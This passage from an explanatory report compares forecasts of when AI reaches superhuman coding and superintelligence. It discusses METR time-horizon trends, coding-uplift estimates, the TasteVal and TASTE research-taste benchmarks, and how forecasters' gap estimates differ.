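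Even if the trend forecast is right, the date remains very uncertain because forecasters set different thresholds for a superhuman coder. The steady trend, starting from 3 hours and 6 minutes, reaches Jurkovic's 250 hours in the second half of 2028 and Lifland's 20,000 hours in early 2031. Nobody can check those thresholds until a superhuman coder exists.

Coding uplift is harder to measure than the time horizon. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's employees estimated it at a factor of about 4 on average. The AI Futures Project compares this with 1.04 to 1.2 from METR's second developer trial, which probably understated the effect. When Epoch AI tested models on its own work, they did best on well-defined coding but still never met the employee standard, which is another reason for caution.

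Jurkovic's forecast for RE-Bench saturation can be scored because saturation has a clear threshold and the forecast's 80% interval ended in November 2026. Lifland and Jurkovic acknowledge that nobody has built benchmarks that could show when AI crosses each milestone, so forecasts for most of the gaps can't be scored. The "other gaps" category has no test of its own even in principle.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) directly measures research taste, which is a separate component in the new model. AI models chose experiments and interpreted the results on eight research tasks, while a fixed AI coder wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one AI chip. Claude Opus 5.5 had a 2.3-fold advantage over the best experts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). The leading models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months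 before that.

The quality of the models' final results, regardless of computing time, showed no such acceleration. The models were also worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from random variation. Neither models nor experts submitted a solution with a genuinely new component, so the test mostly measures skilful use of known methods.

Part of the study is relevant to the weak-feedback gap. For four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and the scores from two models, whose efficiency fell to 49% and 40% of its normal level. Models would make up that loss in three or four months at the recent pace, close to Jurkovic's estimate for the gap, or in 14 to 18 months at the pace before December 2025, close to FutureSearch's. The forecasters measured gaps at the 2024 pace, so the comparison favours FutureSearch. This is only weak evidence, because the drop wasn't statistically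 significant with so few tasks, and choosing experiments isn't the same as coding.

When Jaffe and Sherburn also put their result into the AI Futures Model, using Kokotajlo's settings, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, and it assumes that skills they didn't test, such as deciding which problems are worth solving, improve just as fast. Those skills may be further behind. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another an estimated 77% of the time.

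Listing the gaps probably added little to what the trend already implied about the date. Lifland's gaps method gave a date 16 months later than his trend method in April 2025 and 13 months later in May, while Jurkovic got 2027 from both. But the methods overlap, because both assume that better AI speeds up research and the gaps method also relies on METR's trend, although with a shorter doubling time. Lifland had also already raised his required horizon to allow for some of the same gaps, so the 16-month difference may only reflect the same doubts expressed in two ways.

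The list was more useful for showing what the forecasters disagreed about. Lifland and FutureSearch differed by less than a month on parallel projects but by a year on weak feedback. METR's trend couldn't have shown this because it combines all kinds of difficulty into a single length of time.
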